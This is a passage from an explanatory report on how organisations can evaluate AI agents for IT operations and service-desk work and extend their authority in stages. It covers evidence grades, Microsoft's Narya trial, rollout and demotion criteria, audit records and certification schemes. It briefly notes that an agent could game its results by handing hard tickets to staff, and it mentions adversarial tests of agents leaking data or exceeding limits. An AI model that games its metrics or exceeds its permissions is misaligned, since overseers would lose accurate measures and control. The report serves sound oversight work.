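| E4 | A controlled comparison on live systems that measures recovery and harm | A random half of VPN tickets goes to the agent, and auditors compare the results | Whether the result holds for other tickets |

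E3 is the easiest grade to mistake for proof. ServiceNow's thirteenfold growth in production use would be E3 evidence at most, because it shows that customers use the agents but not that their problems get solved more often.

A grade applies only to the tested part of a system. One system in the survey, RCACopilot, gathers diagnostic data and then has a language model name the cause of an incident. The data collector runs in production, but researchers tested the diagnosis only on past incidents, so the collector's production use doesn't raise the diagnosis's grade. A buyer should likewise be careful not to count a vendor's 20 years of running ticketing software as evidence for an agent it added last spring.

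### The audit of 22 systems

Zhao and colleagues classified each system by the strongest action it took in testing without a new human decision, whatever its designers intended. They assigned systems tested at two neighbouring levels to the higher one. The table converts their levels to the four used here, and its third column shows the number of individual survey entries.

| Authority in the tests | Systems | With live use or a user study (E3) | With a controlled outcome (E4) |
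|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Read-only investigation | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Supervised change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded autonomous change | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two systems that made changes are STRATUS and Nissist. The evidence for STRATUS comes from benchmarks. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the actions its software supports and leaving the rest to engineers. The evidence for it is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The empty row for supervised change is surprising, since Microsoft tells its own customers to start there.

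Zhao and colleagues conclude that evidence becomes scarcer as authority increases. In their own figures, however, the share of systems with E3 evidence stays near half at every level that has any systems, and the clearest decline is in the number of systems. They attribute the pattern to the consequences of mistakes during testing. Bad advice from an agent wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, but a bad restart affects the people who use the service.

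Major outages are also too rare for a quick comparison. Suppose a company fixes 60% of its major outages within an hour and hopes that an agent will raise this to 80%. To have a good chance of detecting that improvement, the company would need to compare about 160 outages, half handled with the agent and half without. At ten outages a year, the test would take 16 years.

The audit covers published research on keeping services running and excludes claims that appear only in marketing. It therefore doesn't cover commercial service-desk products such as ServiceNow's agents, and none of the 22 systems handles password resets. A vendor may have better evidence than it has published, and a buyer can ask for it by grade.

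### What Narya did differently

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found in the literature comes from a system without a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which Microsoft built for its Azure cloud. Azure customers rent virtual machines, which are software computers that share a physical server. Narya predicts which servers are about to fail and picks a precaution from a short list, such as accepting no new virtual machines, moving the running ones elsewhere or restarting the server's operating system.

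Narya's designers thought that nobody could work out the best precaution in advance, so they tested the options on live servers. They randomly assigned each server that Narya predicted would fail to a group, and each group got one action. In some experiments, one option was to do nothing. They then measured how often customers' virtual machines were interrupted over the next 10 to 30 days.

Several details kept the comparison fair:

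- A server that came up twice in one experiment got the same action both times. Otherwise, a server with a dying disk could have counted for both sides.
- Counting began when Narya chose an action, not when the action took effect. A slow action would otherwise have escaped blame for interruptions that happened while it was waiting to start.
- Interruptions on the servers that received the moved machines also counted, so an action couldn't look good by shifting the harm elsewhere.

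Levy and colleagues estimate that Narya reduced interruptions by 26% compared with Microsoft's earlier fixed rules. Always choosing the best available action would have reduced them by 35%. The 26% figure is for March 2020 and combines nine experiments, and the monthly figures mostly lay between 20% and 40%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a fifteen-month comparison, but fifteen months is how long Narya had been running.

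The live tests also corrected expectations based on weaker evidence. A "soft reboot", which restarts a server's operating system while preserving the customers' virtual machines, had done well in a few offline tests. In production it failed on all 51 servers where it was tried, because they didn't meet the conditions for starting it. In another case, 85% of servers with a certain disk error had failed within a week, so moving their virtual machines early seemed clearly worthwhile. But few could be moved in time, and the experiment took months to show a clear benefit, which arose mostly for other reasons.

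Narya could run such experiments because it had thousands of servers to compare and a short list of familiar actions. It also had safeguards, including limits on how many servers it could take out of use at once. About a fifth of its failure predictions were wrong, but customers still benefited because most of the precautions did little harm to a healthy server. A language-model agent that writes its own commands is much harder to test this way, because it may try different repairs each time it handles the same fault.

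Microsoft has run at least one other test of this type. *Deoxys* (2024) describes a comparison that lasted over two months and covered 23 Azure regions, about a third of the production servers. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* claims over 36% fewer reboots for Narya's successor, but that is Microsoft's own figure.

### A fair comparison on a service desk

A service desk is better placed than a server team to run a controlled comparison, because it gets thousands of similar tickets. It could randomly split the organisation's employees into two groups, with the agent handling VPN faults for one and technicians handling them for the other. Assigning employees instead of tickets follows Narya's first rule, because someone whose fault returns stays in the same group.

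A ticket that the agent passes to a technician should still count in the agent's group. Otherwise the agent could improve its results by keeping only the easy tickets. The service desk should also count harm to other people, such as an employee who loses a licence so that someone else can have it.

Even then, small differences are hard to detect. If auditors find errors on 4% of 1,000 agent tickets and 3% of 1,000 staff tickets, the agent's true error rate could be anything from 0.6 percentage points lower than the staff's to 2.6 points higher. To detect a one-point difference reliably, the desk would need over 5,000 tickets in each group.

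### Four stages, one type of ticket at a time

Organisations shouldn't start with a randomised trial on live tickets, and few will. Zhao and colleagues say an agent's first action should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Unlocking ordinary staff accounts meets these criteria well.

An organisation can test an agent by replaying past tickets and recording what it would do, without giving it access to live systems. The agent must see only what was known when each ticket arrived, since the technician's later notes often contain the answer. The service desk should also run a simple script on the same tickets, because there's no reason to use an agent if the script does as well.

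A replay score can mislead in at least two ways. Suppose an agent attempts 300 of 500 tickets and gets 294 right. That is 98% of the tickets it attempted but only 59% of those it received. The agent may also name the right part of the system without understanding the fault. In one benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, 76% of answers named the correct service, but only 20.7% identified the complete set of causes.

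**Running alongside staff.** The agent now reads live tickets and records a proposal for each, while technicians handle the tickets without seeing its proposals. This tests the agent on current data, with its missing records and vague messages, but can't show whether the agent's fix would have worked. When the agent and the technician disagree, either could be right, so a third person should judge both proposals without knowing which is the agent's.

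**Supervised action.** A technician approves each unlock before the agent carries it out, and a separate checker tests the result. This stage could have exposed the problem with Narya's soft reboot, which had passed its offline tests. The desk should count a wrong proposal as the agent's error even if the technician refused it, because nobody will be there to refuse it at the next stage.

**Autonomy for one type of ticket.** The agent unlocks ordinary accounts by itself, at first for a small random share of tickets. Its record with unlocks doesn't justify letting it change group memberships, which should go through the stages separately. Zhao and colleagues expect that agents will gain authority mainly through many narrow permissions of this kind.

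These criteria for account unlocks are illustrative, and a hospital or bank might choose stricter ones.

| Stage | Example of what would justify the next stage |
|---|---|
| Replay | The right decision on 98% of 500 past tickets. Of these, 50 are requests that staff rightly refused, and the agent refuses all 50 |
| Alongside staff | Over four weeks and at least 300 live tickets, the judge rates the agent's proposals at least as highly as the technicians' |
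| Supervised action | At most 3 wrong proposals in 1,000, none of them for an impostor or an account under a security hold |
| Autonomy for 10% of unlocks | After three months, the audited error rate is below 1% and no higher than for staff. The agent may then take all ordinary unlocks |

Even an agent that makes only three errors in 1,000 proposals could have a true error rate of up to 0.9%. Some types of ticket are too rare ever to meet such a standard. If the desk changes eight firewall rules a month, it would need more than three years to collect 300 cases, and by then both the firewall and the model would be different. Firewall changes should therefore stay supervised.

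Someone other than the agent's owner should decide whether to increase its authority, since the owner may have promised savings that depend on the increase. Zhao and colleagues propose a review before any increase to establish, among other things, which of the agent's tools can change a system, what would trigger a rollback, and which test supports the proposed authority.

### When to take authority away

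Promotion has to be reversible. Zhao and colleagues suggest watching how often people overrule the agent, how often its changes have to be undone, and how often it meets incidents outside its approved range. For account unlocks, the desk might use these rules, also illustrative:

- The agent loses its write access immediately if it unlocks an account for an impostor, touches an administrator's account or acts without leaving a log.
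- It returns to supervised action if auditors find three or more errors in a weekly sample of 100 unlocks.
- It returns to running alongside staff if the directory or the sign-in log changes format, until the desk has repeated the replay.

A trigger like the second will sometimes go off by chance. If the true error rate is 1%, a weekly sample of 100 will contain three or more errors about four times a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the trigger has an 88% chance of going off in the first week. Four unnecessary weeks of supervision a year are worth accepting for such an early warning, but the desk needs enough trained technicians to cover them.

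### What governments ask of deployers

Official guidance from 2026 also favours gradual introduction. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guidance is for organisations that build, deploy or operate agents. It advises them to include security controls from the outset and begin with lower-risk tasks.

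PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter summary of the advice, in which organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Unlocking ordinary accounts could qualify as such a task, but repairing a live payment service clearly couldn't. Password resets are doubtful because of the access they give.

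MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a voluntary framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January. Under the framework, deployers should limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework also covers agents an organisation buys, and that the organisation remains legally accountable for what those agents do.

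IMDA updated the framework on 20 May. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* lists least privilege, gradual rollout, continued testing and a way to take a faulty agent offline among the framework's recommendations. The new version also covers automation bias and includes case studies of organisations that have applied it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

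The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its programme on agents later, in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). ExecutiveGov lists the priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Pillsbury, a law firm, also describes a NIST concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get authorisation. At the launch, NIST promised guidance in the coming months, so the initiative gave deployers a list of topics but no requirements.

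### The record of one resolution

An auditor who picks a ticket months later should be able to work out what happened without asking the agent. For the employee the agent put back in the VPN group, the record would need eight parts.

| Part | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Request | Her original message, with the time and the channel she used |
| Identity | How she proved who she was, and which account the agent used |
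| Versions | The exact versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the policy it applied |
| Evidence | Each query and the answer the agent received, including queries that failed |
| Actions | Every command with its settings and response, including commands that a policy check blocked |
| Approvals | Her manager's name, what the approval screen showed and how long the manager took |
| Checks | Each postcondition, the result, and the account that tested it |
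| Outcome | Whether she confirmed the fix, and any reopening, audit finding or reversal afterwards |

The desk has to store a copy of the evidence, because the directory and other sources change. Failed queries belong in the record too, because an agent that found no errors had grounds to continue if the log was complete, but not if half of it was missing. Zhao and colleagues also propose that the agent record which explanation each query was meant to test.

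Version details are the part of the record most likely to be missing. A model's product name isn't enough, because the vendor can update the model without renaming it. Narya's log included the model's version, the action it chose and the probability it had given to each option. Microsoft's engineers could later use these probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

Even a complete record doesn't let an auditor replay the decision exactly, because a language model can give different answers to the same input and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that made the decision. The auditor can only judge whether the action was reasonable given the evidence on file. The service desk should remove passwords and tokens from the record before storing it, and restrict who can read the rest because it will contain personal data.

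### Why a new model needs new tests

Test results are specific to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and data. The SOCpilot study found that the same policy text can affect two models very differently. An organisation that has refined its instructions for one model therefore can't assume that they will work with the next.

An update can make an agent better on average and still make it unsafe. Suppose the old version mishandles 10 of 500 replayed unlock tickets and the new one mishandles 6. If its 6 errors include unlocking two accounts under a security hold that the old version left locked, the new version shouldn't unlock accounts by itself. The desk has to compare the versions ticket by ticket to find new errors like these.

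The model can also stay the same while the systems around it change. Levy and colleagues give the example of a slow processor, which could be a sign that the server is about to fail until an update makes healthy processors slow down to save energy. The old rule would then trigger precautions on healthy servers. In another case, Narya's software missed a change in the format of some important signals, and only its monitoring revealed the problem.

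Repeating every stage after each update is impractical. If a vendor updates its model every two months and the full introduction takes five months, the agent will never work alone. It is more practical to rerun the replay automatically with every change, including all of the agent's known past mistakes, and to choose further tests by the size of the change. After a small edit to the instructions, a replay without errors might be enough. A new model should also spend a week or two under supervision, then work alone again on a small share of tickets.

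Whether an organisation can test an update before adopting it depends on the vendor. The contract should require notice of updates and let the customer keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. If the vendor switches everyone on the same day, the customer's safest option is to put the agent back under supervision that morning.

### What outside assurance covers

A customer can test an agent on its own tickets, but it usually can't inspect the vendor's staff, servers or development process. Outside assurance can cover some of that, though every type has gaps.

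| Practice | What somebody examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, with policies, risk assessments and assigned responsibilities | How often any particular agent is right |
| SOC 2 report | A supplier's controls for security, and for any other areas it chose to include | The customer's own settings, and usually whether results are correct |
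| Audit of controls over financial reporting | Who can get into systems that feed the company's accounts, and who approves changes to them | Systems that don't affect the accounts |
| AIUC-1 certification | Safeguards for a specific agent, and its behaviour in technical tests | Agents and tools outside the scope the vendor chose |
| Adversarial testing | Whether an attacker can make the agent leak data or exceed its limits | Most ordinary mistakes on honest tickets |
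| Insurance | How likely claims are and how much they might cost | Harm the policy excludes, or that nobody notices |

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months, which is far more useful for an agent that acts every day. The section on "processing integrity", which covers whether a system does its work completely and accurately, is optional, so a buyer should check whether the supplier included it.

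US-listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and an agent that grants access to the accounting system becomes part of those controls. An auditor might pick 25 access changes and ask for proof that the right person approved each one beforehand. If the agent alone received the request, approved it and made the change, the company would struggle to show that anyone independent had checked it.

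AIUC-1 is a newer scheme made for agents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains that certification combines adversarial testing with an audit, in which BSI, a British standards and certification company, examines the vendor's governance and operational controls. AIUC, the company behind the scheme, accredits the auditors itself. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the scheme is a commercial initiative by one small company.

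Adversarial testing would probably have caught the fault in Meta's account-recovery tool, since one obvious test is to ask the tool to send a reset link to a stranger's address. But a test result applies only to the set-up that the testers attacked, so a vendor's clean result is weak evidence for a customer who has since given the agent administrator permissions.

AIUC also links certification to insurance through the Lloyd's of London market. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with an AIUC co-founder and an auditor, argues that insurance gives the tester a financial stake in getting the result right. This is a good incentive in principle, but insurers lack a reliable public figure for how often agents do harm, which makes the risk hard to price. A buyer should also check whether the policy covers the agent's own mistakes or only attacks by outsiders.

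### Do certificates show that tickets are resolved correctly?

Critics can object that certificates cover procedures, not whether the agent resolves tickets correctly. A vendor could pass the audit by having a policy for reviewing its agent's errors, holding the meetings and keeping the minutes, even if the agent puts one employee in 20 in the wrong group. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can establish that the management system works without opening any tickets.

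Supporters of AIUC-1 reply that their scheme tests what agents do. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, describes it as an operational standard with testable requirements and quarterly third-party testing. According to the Zeno.FM episode, an agent passes or fails thousands of simulated attacks. Salesforce, which sells agents, also belongs to the consortium, so some supporters have an interest in certificates that customers will accept.

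This reply answers part of the objection. Tests of behaviour are better evidence than minutes of meetings, and auditors of financial controls also look at real transactions. But showing that an agent resists attacks doesn't show that it can solve an honest employee's problem. The vendor's certificate also can't cover the customer's own data. If the personnel system lists an employee under her old department, a certified agent may follow every rule and still restore access she shouldn't have.

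The objection overlooks that procedures also help keep test results useful after the test. Suppose a desk has measured a 0.5% error rate over 5,000 unlocks. That figure is useful next month only if nobody changes the model without telling the desk, alters the logs or lets a second agent use the same account. A customer can't observe most of this from outside, but a Type 2 auditor can test it. A certificate can therefore give the customer some reason to believe that the agent running in September is the one the customer tested in June, though the customer still needs its own test to know whether that agent was any good.
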